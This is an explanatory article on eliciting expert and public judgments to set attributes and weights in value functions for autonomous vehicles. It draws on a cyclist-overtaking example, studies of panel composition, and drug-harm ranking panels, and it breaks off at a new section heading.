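# Expert elicitation for the value functions of autonomous vehicles and other autonomous systems

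## Value functions, attributes and weights

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgments from specialists in a form that a model can use. Researchers on autonomous vehicles use it to build value functions, which are rules that give each possible outcome a number so that a system can prefer the outcome with the higher number. To build one, somebody has to list the attributes (the things that matter in judging an outcome), choose a scale to measure each, and set the weights. A weight is how much moving from the worst to the best level of one attribute counts compared with the same move on the others. The panel of specialists who answer the questions is usually small.

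Such a rule is needed in ordinary driving. Suppose a vehicle comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line, which drivers may not cross. The opposite lane is empty. The vehicle can stay behind the cyclist, overtake wide by crossing the line, or overtake narrowly without crossing it. These options differ in four attributes: the gap to the cyclist, legality, delay, and the occupants' comfort. Staying behind is legal but slow. Both passes save the same amount of time, but the wide one breaks the law and the narrow one leaves the cyclist less room.

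*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adapted this situation from a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) reports a simulation of a similar encounter, in which the vehicle reached its goal in 35 seconds by following the cyclist and in 18 seconds by overtaking, a difference of 17 seconds.

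### How a planner turns manoeuvres into numbers

The planner is the part of the vehicle's software that chooses where to drive next. It generates several candidate paths, predicts what will happen on each, scores the predictions and takes the path with the best score. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a planner that uses a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will develop, to generate a short video of the future for each candidate path. A scoring rule then rates each predicted future from 0 to 1 on safety margin, progress and comfort, and takes a weighted average of the ratings. It multiplies this average by a separate safety term, which shrinks if the predicted future contains a collision, and shrinks more if the collision comes early.

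The simplest scoring rule only adds. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, write it as:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is the state of the world that the planner predicts for one manoeuvre, and Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, such as the gap to the cyclist in metres. The function uᵢ converts that level into a score on a common scale, typically from 0 for the worst level in the model to 1 for the best. The distance between those two levels is the attribute's range. Each score is multiplied by its weight wᵢ, and Σ denotes the sum of the results over all attributes. In the cyclist example, the planner calculates U for each of the three manoeuvres, adding four products each time, and carries out the manoeuvre with the largest total.

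Adding attribute scores assumes, among other things, that the value of improving one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Working planners often depart from simple addition where safety is concerned. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines rule-based and learned planners, multiplies the total by three safety scores, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, however much progress the vehicle makes. It uses comfort as a tiebreaker.

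Fields differ more in their vocabulary than in their mathematics. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how the terms correspond. Motion planners minimise a cost, which is value with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, each step of a drive earns a reward and the designer wants the total to be high. A utility function is a value function whose numbers can also be averaged over uncertain outcomes, which a vehicle needs when it is unsure what a cyclist will do.

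Averaging costs over possible traffic futures makes a planner's weights easier to interpret. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) gives collision, clearance, progress and comfort the weights 100, 10, 1 and 1, and measures progress as metres travelled divided by 50. Leaving the clearance penalty aside, a certain collision therefore counts as much as losing 5,000 metres of progress. Because the planner averages over possible futures, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision counts as much as losing 50 metres. Few people would guess this trade-off from the weights alone, or defend it without further thought.

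### Two lines of ancestry

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the theory behind the additive formula its standard form in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which includes cases such as the siting of an airport for Mexico City. In their procedure, an analyst splits a decision into objectives, finds an attribute to measure each, and questions the decision-maker about one attribute at a time and then about trade-offs. Decision analysts have since applied this procedure to driving. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* sets out a general tree of objectives, candidate attributes and multi-attribute utility functions, which a government, manufacturer or passenger group can adjust to its own ethical outlook and test in simulation.

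The second line of work comes from AI safety research. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, start from the danger that a capable system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted. Their examples include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles. They attribute part of this danger to functions that assign value only to end results. Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, assigns value to the whole transition from starting state through action to outcome, as the people judging it experience it. Their companion paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), writes this as a function of state, action and next state. It proposes a personal function for every member of society and aggregates these into an ethical goal function, a value function meant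 to encode the society's moral preferences.

The cyclist example shows why the value function has to include the action. Whether the vehicle passes wide or narrow, it ends up ahead of an unhurt cyclist at about the same time. A rule based only on the end state could not distinguish the two passes, because the gap and the line crossing occur during the manoeuvre. In the additive formula, x must therefore include the manoeuvre as well as its result.

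Aliman and Kester call their framework non-normative because it does not specify which preferences are right, and they expect society to revise the function as its values and science change. But someone must still choose whose experience counts, which is a normative decision in the ordinary sense. Gros and colleagues leave the appointment of these "experiencers" to a moral authority, typically a governance body or legislature. Reed and colleagues proposed in 2021 that self-driving systems should have to follow ethical goal functions, according to the consultancy Reed Mobility (2023). *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) estimates one such function from students' choices between described scenarios.

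### Ranking manoeuvres and ranking policies

Studies with similar titles and panels can produce numbers for quite different purposes. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) questioned 19 researchers from engineering, computer science, philosophy, public policy and organisational behaviour. The panel weighed 13 harms and 8 benefits under four schemes: no autonomous vehicles, unregulated deployment, regulated private ownership, and regulated commercial fleets. It judged both regulated schemes less harmful than the other two. The result is a value model for policies, to be used by a legislator or a transport department.

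For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about what a single vehicle should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre. They then showed them a video of a vehicle behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to reach. The interviews yielded 13 categories of reasons, including safety, compliance with rules, efficiency and comfort. Such reasons can inform a value function inside the vehicle, but the interviews did not produce weights for them.

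One kind ranks national deployment schemes, and the other ranks a vehicle's manoeuvres, such as ways of passing a cyclist. The policy panel's list includes drivers' lost jobs and the marginalisation of communities, which don't depend on whether the vehicle passes the cyclist or waits. Even when an attribute appears on both lists, its weight on one doesn't apply to the other, because a weight refers to a range, and the range of deaths between two national deployment schemes has little to do with the range of risk between two ways of passing a bicycle.

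### Why ask specialists

Without elicitation, engineers choose the terms of the value function themselves. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 rewarded behaviour the designers thought would lead to good driving, instead of measuring good outcomes. Some rewarded staying near the middle of the lane, and others rewarded not changing lanes. A reward for staying near the middle of the lane discourages the vehicle from moving over to give a cyclist room. Designers also commonly adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained vehicle drove better. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of the people it affects.

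Hand-set terms can decide the outcome even in work whose purpose is ethical. In their cyclist simulation, Suryana and colleagues gave equal weight to a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about distance and about not having a car following behind. The overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This is partly because each score is an average over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief close pass has little effect, while time spent following lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's. Suryana and colleagues report that other weights change the ranking, and they offer the case as an illustration of their method. It is not evidence that close passes are acceptable.

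Systems that learn to drive from recordings trade delay against risk, consistently or not, but nobody has written their priorities down. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, argue that such a system may put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety without anyone noticing. They propose keeping learned perception and adding an explicit goal function. The Wisconsin planner is built roughly this way, with a learned predictor and a scoring rule that anyone can read, so developers can use deep learning without giving up explicit weights.

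Some researchers put the questions directly to the public, but respondents may not know which consequences are possible. Five of the 18 specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed expected that if the car stayed behind the cyclist, the human driver would lose patience, take the wheel and overtake. Others pointed out that a car close behind puts stress on the cyclist. A respondent who has thought of neither will see staying behind as slow but safe and rate it too highly.

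Knowing the consequences of a decision does not make specialists authorities on what matters. A 2025 working paper by Cass, Brown and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that people's priorities for autonomous vehicles differ from those of policy-makers and developers. The specialists interviewed for *Bearing the weight* (2024) felt responsible for how the vehicles behave but ill equipped to deal with the ethical questions.

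### Judgments of fact and judgments of value

The likelihood of a collision if the vehicle passes narrowly is a question of fact, even when the only answer available is a specialist's estimate, while how much a given risk of collision matters against a delay is a question of value. In the additive formula, x and Aᵢ(x) represent the facts, and uᵢ and wᵢ represent the values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the same distinction for ethical rules in general. A principle states which condition an action must meet, and empirical work determines whether the action meets it.

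A vehicle can make a bad decision because of a flaw in its world model or in its goal function. The Wisconsin researchers gave two existing world models dashcam footage from just before real crashes. The models often predicted that no collision would follow, because their training data contained almost only safe outcomes. A vehicle that relies on such predictions can score a dangerous path as highly as a cautious one, even if a panel has chosen the weights carefully. The researchers addressed this by adding accident videos to the training data. Gros and colleagues would make developers responsible for the world model and have regulators oversee the goal function.

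Predictions and endorsements are easily confused in interviews. Suryana and colleagues asked what the road users in the video *will* do next, and some specialists also said what the vehicle *should* do. The analysts separated the two kinds of answer, since pooling them would have counted predictions as endorsements. The difference was large. Several specialists expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist, mostly because manufacturers program vehicles to obey traffic law and avoid risk, but only one, the panel's specialist in law, said that it should.

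In the same interviews, one specialist cited safety as a reason for following, since overtaking is risky, and another cited it as a reason for overtaking, since a very slow car disrupts traffic. The two may agree on how much safety matters but disagree about where the danger lies. Traffic data, rather than a higher weight on safety, could settle that disagreement.

Rating scales can also mix factual estimates with value judgments. The policy panel of Dubljevic and colleagues rated each harm under each scheme from "no harm" to "extreme harm", and gave weights in a separate survey. A respondent who gave road deaths under commercial fleets a low rating might expect few deaths, or might take a milder view of each one. To elicit the value judgment alone, an interviewer has to state the facts first, such as the collision risk of each way past the cyclist, and then ask how much the difference matters.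 The people best able to estimate the risk may have no better claim than anyone else to judge how much it matters.

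## Who should sit on the panel

Panels usually supply both factual estimates and value judgments, so whoever appoints the members influences the weights. Organisers can make that influence visible by publishing the procedure they use to choose members.

### Choosing members step by step

The procedure starts from the model. The organisers write down what somebody has to know to fill in each part of the value function, and then look for people who know it. For the vehicle behind the cyclist, their notes might look like this:

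| What the model needs | Who is likely to know it | Leaning to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately the vehicle can keep a gap, and what its sensors miss | Engineers who build or test planners | Preference for rules that are easy to program; concern for an employer's liability |
| How injuries depend on speed and passing distance | Crash investigators, road-safety researchers | Little attention to anything except injury |
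| When the law excuses crossing a solid line | Traffic lawyers, regulators, police | Attachment to existing rules |
| How a close pass, or a car following behind, affects the rider | Cyclists | Little concern for other people's delay |
| How long people wait before they take the wheel | Driving instructors, researchers who study how people use machines | Focus on the person inside the vehicle |
| Whether the list omits a consideration or counts one twice | Ethicists, decision analysts | Loyalty to a theory they have defended in print |

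Each row needs at least two people, or one person's opinion will represent a whole field. In the study by Suryana and colleagues, the only specialist in law was also the only participant who thought the vehicle should wait behind the cyclist.

Panels that rank drugs by harm have followed such a procedure more openly than most. Broman and colleagues (2025) recruited an American panel for *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* by searching the literature and their own contacts. They invited 45 people, and 17 took part, including at least two with expertise on each of the 19 drugs and three who had recovered from problematic drug use.

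The paper lists each member's name and post, so readers can look for shared interests. Five of the 17 members worked at the host university, and two of the five people who drew up the invitations also sat on the panel. Three members held posts at centres for psychedelic research, and the panel ranked three psychedelics (magic mushrooms, LSD and ayahuasca) as the least harmful drugs on its list. Earlier panels had also ranked mushrooms and LSD among the least harmful, so these members' posts do not discredit the result.

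The last step is to record who is missing from the panel. Broman and colleagues note that their three members with lived experience were all professionals in recovery, and that people who currently use drugs or are unemployed might judge the harms differently. The policy panel of Dubljevic and colleagues consisted entirely of researchers. The record should also include refusals. Of the 45 people invited to the American panel, 28 did not take part, and if most of them had come from one field, that field would have been underrepresented.

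### The people who build and regulate the vehicles

Engineers and regulators are obvious candidates for a vehicle panel. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 46 of them, 24 from a Swiss group and 22 from an international one. Thirty-three had worked directly on autonomous vehicles, ten had experience in general automation or traffic control, and three worked in regulatory bodies.

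The interviewers described two emergencies. In one, a vehicle comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls onto the road, and the vehicle can either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After the first answer to each case, the interviewer changed the details, for instance by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the answer still held.

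Seventeen of the 46 interviewees cited the number of lives at stake. Ten thought obeying the rules of the road was most important. Ten considered who had taken on or caused the risk, and eight of these would not let the vehicle swerve into the pedestrian however the interviewer changed the case, because the occupant had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had not. Five considered the character of the victims, and three would protect the occupant regardless. Some gave more than one kind of reason, and six avoided the question.

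Some of these answers depend on facts more than on values. Two of the specialists who preferred hitting one person to hitting a group argued that a single person's movements are easier to predict, so they might answer differently if prediction software improved.

The interviews cannot show how much weight specialists give to rules compared with numbers of lives, because each person heard different follow-up questions. But they do show that people in the same line of work start from different principles. In *That's just weird*, which draws on the same 46 interviews, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) call for more work to unify experts' ethical opinions. A record of the disagreement is more useful to someone assembling a panel, because a panel drawn from the ten rule-followers would probably give legality more weight than one drawn from the 17 who counted lives.

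The way participants are recruited can hide such differences. The interviewers found some participants by asking others to suggest names, which is quick but tends to reach people who already know each other. Most participants also came from Western countries.

*Bearing the weight* covers 24 specialists in Switzerland, apparently the Swiss part of the same sample. Twelve accepted that as programmers or designers they would carry some moral responsibility for how the vehicles behave, while five said they carried none. Asked whether their personal moral framework would be a suitable guide for programming a vehicle's behaviour in collisions, two said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. One programmer would refuse to program that behaviour without clear guidelines. Only one of the 24 described thinking systematically about the basis of their moral views, and 11 traced theirs to their upbringing,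 often to parents or religion.

Seventeen developers wanted an ethical framework from outside. Fourteen said a mixture of groups should write it, such as industry, government, academia and the public. The sample is small and from one country, but it is evidence against a panel made up only of developers, since many of them would not want the job.

### What specialists and other people each miss

Rodak, Pędzierska and colleagues (2020) directly compared specialists with other people in *User requirements for autonomous vehicles*. They studied the moment when a partly automated vehicle hands control back to the driver. Eighty-five people they classed as experts set priorities for a list of requirements, from "must have" to "would like later". Fifty visitors to a transport congress in Warsaw then rated 25 of those requirements from 1 to 5.

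If the visitors' most frequent answer counts as their priority, the two groups agreed on 12 requirements and differed on 13. (Rodak and colleagues give 13 agreements, but their table of answers yields 12.) Where the groups differed, the visitors gave six requirements a higher priority than the experts did and seven a lower one.

The experts seem to have underrated some basic needs. Thirty-five of the 50 visitors said that the vehicle *must* check whether the driver is under the influence of alcohol or drugs before handing back control, and 39 said that the displays and controls *must* be easy to understand. The experts had rated both as things the vehicle *should* have. The visitors gave less importance to simulator training and to measuring how well the driver takes over. The experts considered both essential, probably because they know how badly a takeover can go.

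The experts included ordinary car drivers, and the visitors may have included transport students and researchers, so the comparison probably understates the gap between specialists and the public. Several results were also decided by one or two votes. For example, the visitors agreed with the experts by only 22 votes to 21 that the system must check whether drivers have understood their training. A larger fault is that the visitors could rate the experts' list but not add to it, so the study could not reveal any requirement that all 85 experts had overlooked. A panel organiser can avoid this by asking the second group for its own list before showing it the first group's list.

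### How the mix of members moves a weight

The effect of composition is easy to calculate. Suppose that every engineer gives legality a weight of 0.30 and every ethicist gives it 0.10. A panel of 7 engineers and 5 ethicists produces an average of

(7 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.10) / 12 ≈ 0.22

and a panel of 3 engineers and 9 ethicists produces

(3 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.10) / 12 = 0.15

The weight has fallen by almost a third, even though nobody has changed their mind. In general, the average weight is 0.10 + 0.20*p*, where *p* is the share of panel members who are engineers.

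A shift of this size can change what the vehicle does. Suppose both panels give delay a weight of 0.18, and the weight left after legality and delay goes to the gap and comfort, where staying behind and passing wide score the same. Staying behind gets the full score for legality and none for delay, and passing wide gets the reverse. The vehicle then stays behind if legality has a weight of 0.22, and passes wide, crossing the line, if it has a weight of 0.15. The result changes between five engineers and four on a panel of 12, so replacing one member can change the manoeuvre.

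Organisers can reduce the effect by averaging within each discipline first and then across disciplines. Both panels then arrive at 0.20. But the organisers have then chosen to give engineers and ethicists equal influence, and adding a third discipline would change the weights again. The simplest safeguard is to publish each group's average beside the overall one. If the gap between groups is large, readers can see that the result depends on the mix and recalculate it for a mix they think fairer. Enlarging the panel in the same proportions does not help.

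### Would a second panel agree?

If composition matters this much, a second panel might give a different answer. Few value models have been elicited twice, but drug-harm rankings have. In *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), a panel of drug experts met for a one-day workshop and scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 kinds of harm, including death, dependence, crime and economic cost. The panel then weighted the criteria and added up the weighted scores. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

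A European panel of 40 experts from 21 countries later scored the same drugs on the same criteria. It gave alcohol 72 points, heroin 55 and crack 50. The correlation between the two panels' totals was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

The two panels were not independent, however. The European organisers recruited through the British committee's network, and two members of the European panel had sat on the British one. David Nutt and Lawrence Phillips, who wrote the British study with a third author, taught the European panel the method but did not score. The organisers did not brief the members on the British scores beforehand, yet 293 of the 320 individual scores were the same. Zeros and round numbers may explain some of the matches, but with so many on a 100-point scale, it is hard to treat the scores as two independent sets of judgments.

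Other comparisons had less in common, and the agreement was lower:

| Panels compared | Criteria | People in common | Correlation of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 2010 and European | The same 16 | Two members, two organisers | 0.99 |
| British 2010 and American | The 16, plus two more | The facilitator, Phillips | 0.87 |
| British 2010 and Dutch | 16 against 5 | None reported | 0.80 to 0.84 |
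| European and German | The same 16, grouped into 5 | None reported | 0.73 |
| British 2007 and British 2010 | 9 against 16 | Nutt | 0.70 |

The German figure comes from *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (2020), for which Bonnet, Specka and colleagues sent separate questionnaires to addiction doctors and held no meeting. Nutt took part in both British studies, but they used different criteria and scales, and their results agreed least of all. Having people in common therefore does not guarantee agreement on its own, and the German result suggests that using the same criteria does not either. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the rest constant. Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences between countries and periods. For example, the American panel ranked alcohol fifth, behind fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack and heroin.

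Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, point out that one senior researcher took part in five earlier drug-harm panels, two in Britain and one each in Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and that this probably made the results more consistent. They also found that ChatGPT-4's ratings were closer to the panels' than those of 110 medical students were. ChatGPT-4 may have learned from the panels' published reports, so its agreement with them cannot count as an independent check.

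For anyone building a value function, a panel's weights are more informative than its totals. The British panel gave crime 10.2% of the total weight and the European panel gave it 2.9%, yet their totals matched almost perfectly. When Bonnet and colleagues replaced their own weights with the European ones, the ranking hardly changed. If one option is worse than another on most attributes, as heroin is compared with mushrooms, almost any weights will rank them the same way. The choice between waiting behind a cyclist and crossing the line depends more on the weights, because each option is better on something. A high correlation between two panels' rankings is therefore poor evidence that they agree on weights, and it is better to compare the weights directly, before and after any group discussion. The European panel settled its numbers by consensus and kept no individual ratings, so nobody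 can recalculate its weights for a different mix of members.

Two panels can also repeat the same mistake. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected that the British model measured harm to users per person but most harm to others across the whole population. Tobacco, with 8.5 million smokers in Britain, therefore scored 26, not far above the 19 for GHB, a sedative with about 50,000 users. Nutt and colleagues describe the user criteria as showing individual harm, but Phillips told the American panel that earlier experts had also counted the number of users. If members of different panels understood the criteria differently, no one could have told from their matching totals.

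According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but good enough to be useful, and that politicians already reduce a drug's harms to a single point when they classify it. This is a fair defence of using a single number, but it does not show that this panel's weights are right.

### Whose values should set the weights

Nutt and colleagues argue that because weighting depends on judgment, a group of experts working to consensus does it best. Caulkins and colleagues agree that it depends on judgment, but argue that the public cannot simply hand value judgments over to scientists without asking whether the scientists' values are representative. Their example of such a judgment is the British panel's decision that the risk of dying directly from a drug should count 80% as much as the other ways in which drug use shortens life.

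Evidence supports experts' authority only on the factual half of the work, which is scoring. Nutt and colleagues compared their panel's scores for dependence with an American survey and found a correlation of 0.95 across five drugs. They acknowledge that no objective data can check the weights this way. A better argument for specialists is that they understand what the ends of each scale mean, such as how the smallest gap in the model affects a cyclist. But organisers can brief other people on this before asking them for weights.

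Specialists' values may also conflict with rules that a public body has already adopted. In 2017 a German government ethics commission rejected sacrificing uninvolved people to save others in a collision. Milford and colleagues consider the specialists who counted lives directly opposed to that position, although some scholars read the German rules as allowing calculations of risk. Germany later based an amendment to its traffic law on the rules. If a manufacturer took its weights from such specialists, the law might forbid the result.

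One reply is to have specialists supply the attributes and the public or its legislators supply the weights. Broman and colleagues come close to this when they call for a public consultation on the weights in their model. The division is sensible, but specialists still make value judgments when they choose the attributes, because any attribute they leave out has a weight of zero, whatever the public thinks of it. The drug panels show how much the list depends on who writes it. New Zealand's panel added spiritual damage and harm passed between generations to the British criteria, and the American panel added withdrawal and legal consequences. The public therefore needs to be able to add attributes as well as weight them.

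Specialists also have to check whether the formula can express what people want to say. Caulkins and colleagues give the example of dependence. People cannot give up water, but it does no harm, and arsenic is deadly, but nobody wants to take it. The danger comes from dependence and harm together, which no set of weights in a simple sum can represent. Similarly, in driving, a narrow gap to a cyclist matters much more at 80 kilometres an hour than at walking pace, and a legislator who could only adjust separate weights for gap and speed could not express this.

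Caulkins and colleagues also object to using this division of labour to make drug law at all. Legislators choose between policies, and a score for alcohol's harm under present law does not show what a ban would do. This objection has less force for a vehicle, because its planner predicts and compares the consequences of each manoeuvre. They propose a table with a row for each substance under each policy and a column for each kind of harm, but no total, so that policymakers can weigh the columns. A vehicle needs a total because its planner has to choose while the car is moving, but the table could still help the people who set the weights in advance. Specialists would fill in the gap, the delay and the legal position for each way past the cyclist, and a citizens' panel or a parliamentary committee would decide how much each difference matters. If no public body sets the weights, the software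 will keep the ones its developers chose.

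## Finding the attributes with open and structured questions

Organisers can ask a panel for attributes with open-ended or structured questions. An open-ended question, such as "What should count when the vehicle decides how to pass the cyclist?", lets people answer in their own words. A structured question gives them fixed items to tick, rate, rank or choose between. Open-ended questions can turn up considerations the organisers never thought of, but people can only name what comes to mind. A list reminds them of things they would have forgotten. It also shows them what the organisers think is worth asking about, and anything left off it may never come up. Organisers can use both kinds of question, but the order matters.

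### What people leave off their own lists

An objective is something a person wants from a decision, and an attribute measures how far an option achieves it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how many of their own objectives people forget. They asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and to write down every objective that mattered to the choice. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 objectives and marked which of those matched something they had already written.

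Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average, their own lists covered 6.0 of the items they ticked, and they recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. The objectives they forgot were often important. Of the students, 71% had missed at least one of the five items they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

Laziness does not seem to explain the gaps in the students' lists. If the students had simply stopped writing too soon, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern.

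Their second study repeated the exercise with 70 students on a weekend MBA course, who recalled 6.6 objectives on average and recognised 7.7 more. The students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 79% had failed to recall one of their top five objectives, and 35% had failed to recall the most important.

In the third study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still recalled an average of only 6.8 objectives and recognised 7.9 more. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the recalled objectives at 7.4 on average and the recognised ones at 6.8. A decoy objective that the researchers added, the chance to mentor other employees, scored 2.9, so the students were not rating everything highly.

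The finding that people miss about half their objectives is still rough, because the count depends on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list, for example, had separate items for improving a résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. On the other hand, the students were generous in matching their own entries to the list, which made their recall look better than it was.

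The researchers' list was also incomplete. Students in the first study wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that were not on it. Several named the school's ranking, which the researchers had missed even after brainstorming and talking to former MBA students. The researchers added it to the list for the second study.

All these participants were students making personal decisions. A specialist asked about the cyclist must also consider what matters to other people, so specialists might forget more objectives than the students did, or their training might help them forget fewer. People who know a subject well can still miss objectives. When Keeney interviewed 12 executives about their own company, they also left out many of the objectives they later endorsed.

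### Prompts that help people remember

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, then looked for ways to get fuller lists. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, and afterwards asked the students why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough.

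Examples did not broaden students' thinking. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, one group started with a blank page and another with four sample objectives, three of which concerned reputation or ranking. Students who saw the samples later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who started with a blank page. The samples probably kept those students' attention on similar objectives.

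A third group wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs". These students listed more objectives than the blank-page group, 12.7 against 9.2, but missed just as many items on the master list, because the headings led them to give more detail without adding new kinds of objectives.

Headings seemed to help more on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives unaided and then added 4.5 under headings. But the study had no comparison group, so the second attempt alone might have produced the gain. An experiment with 295 MBA students separated the effect of headings from the effect of trying again. Everyone listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six instructions. Five began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first, and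 that most can add more with a little thought.

| Instruction after the first list | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

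Asking people to check their lists had almost no effect, while the warning multiplied the additions by five. Students also added more when given larger targets, although those who had to find nine objectives found about five on average. Using the headings with the warning produced less than one extra objective, a difference that could be due to chance. The students rated their additions as highly as their first answers, so the additions were not just padding.

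### The order of the questions

People can read a list after answering freely, but they cannot answer freely after reading a list. Each question should therefore give away a little more than the one before. For the vehicle behind the cyclist, the sequence could run like this:

1. Each specialist, working alone, writes down everything that should count when the vehicle chooses between waiting and passing.
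2. The organiser warns them that first lists usually leave out about half of what matters, asks them to double theirs, and offers headings: the cyclist, the people in the car, other traffic, the law, and effects that outlast the trip.
3. The specialists tick the relevant items on a master list, which the organiser has compiled from published studies and other members' answers.
4. The organiser asks what is still missing.

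The headings come before the master list because they direct people to kinds of attributes without naming the attributes themselves. The last question is necessary because master lists also have gaps, as the missing school ranking showed. Bond and colleagues recommend aiming to double the first list. They also advise groups to wait to discuss their ideas until every member has finished, since hearing other people's ideas can distract members from their own. None of their experiments compared the whole sequence with a different one, so the case for it depends on separate evidence for each step.

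Organisers can check how much their list has steered the panel by recording the step at which each attribute first appeared. If most attributes appeared only at the third step, the panel has mainly approved the organisers' own ideas. Organisers can also include a few irrelevant items on the master list to see whether members tick too freely.

### A questionnaire that began with a list

In the paper that sets out the additive formula, Gros and colleagues began with a ready-made list. They adapted it from biomedical ethics, because doctors who share out scarce treatment face similar conflicts. The harm that a patient suffers without treatment became harm to a pedestrian, and the cost of treatment became delay and damage to the car. A patient's responsibility for an illness became a pedestrian's responsibility for stepping out without looking. The result was ten attributes. (The abstract mentions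 11, which is the number of scenario topics.)

The respondents were 100 lay people, all students or university staff under 35. They read about traffic situations, each with a critical version, in which serious harm was likely, and a non-critical version. In one critical scenario, the brakes fail as the vehicle approaches two pedestrians on a crossing, one a cashier and the other a lawyer. For every scenario, respondents rated the relevance of all ten attributes from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They also explained their ratings in their own words and could add attributes.

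| Attribute | What it covers | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Injury or death | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | Distress to victims and their families | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | Disability, for example | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | Whether the pedestrian caused the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | Everyone's claim to a certain length of life | 3.08 | 2.59 |
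| Legality | Whether the vehicle's action is lawful | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery | Choosing at random | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Self-preservation | Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | Delay | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | A person's supposed value to society | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Each figure is the attribute's highest average rating among the scenarios it applied to, because Gros and colleagues wanted to know whether the attribute was ever relevant. They single out four attributes whose ratings differed significantly between the two kinds of scenario: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. They suggest that the weights in a value function may have to change with the level of danger.

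The ratings do not establish that, because a relevance rating is not tied to a particular range of outcomes. A pedestrian may die when the brakes have failed, whereas a scraped door may be the worst that can happen on a quiet street. That would explain why damage to the car scored almost as high there as physical harm. The scores do not show that a scraped door matters almost as much as a broken leg. With the same weights, a function that measures injury on a proper scale would count the brake failure as far worse. Ratings like these can help decide which attributes to include, but they cannot serve as weights, which the same group estimated in a separate choice experiment.

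At the end of the questionnaire, respondents split 51 to 49 on whether the ten attributes completely defined the vehicle's decision-making. The most common suggestion was to consider the surroundings, such as whether the vehicle was in a city or on an empty country road, and how a crash would affect them. Gros and colleagues added two attributes that had no equivalent in biomedical ethics: environmental harm, which covers damage to nature, animals and property, and energy efficiency.

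Passenger comfort is missing even from the revised list, possibly because the vehicle is empty in the published examples of the scenarios. This may also be why arrival time scored so low. Respondents who are asked about an empty car can overlook passengers' interests even if they have several chances to add attributes.

### Drawings and animations

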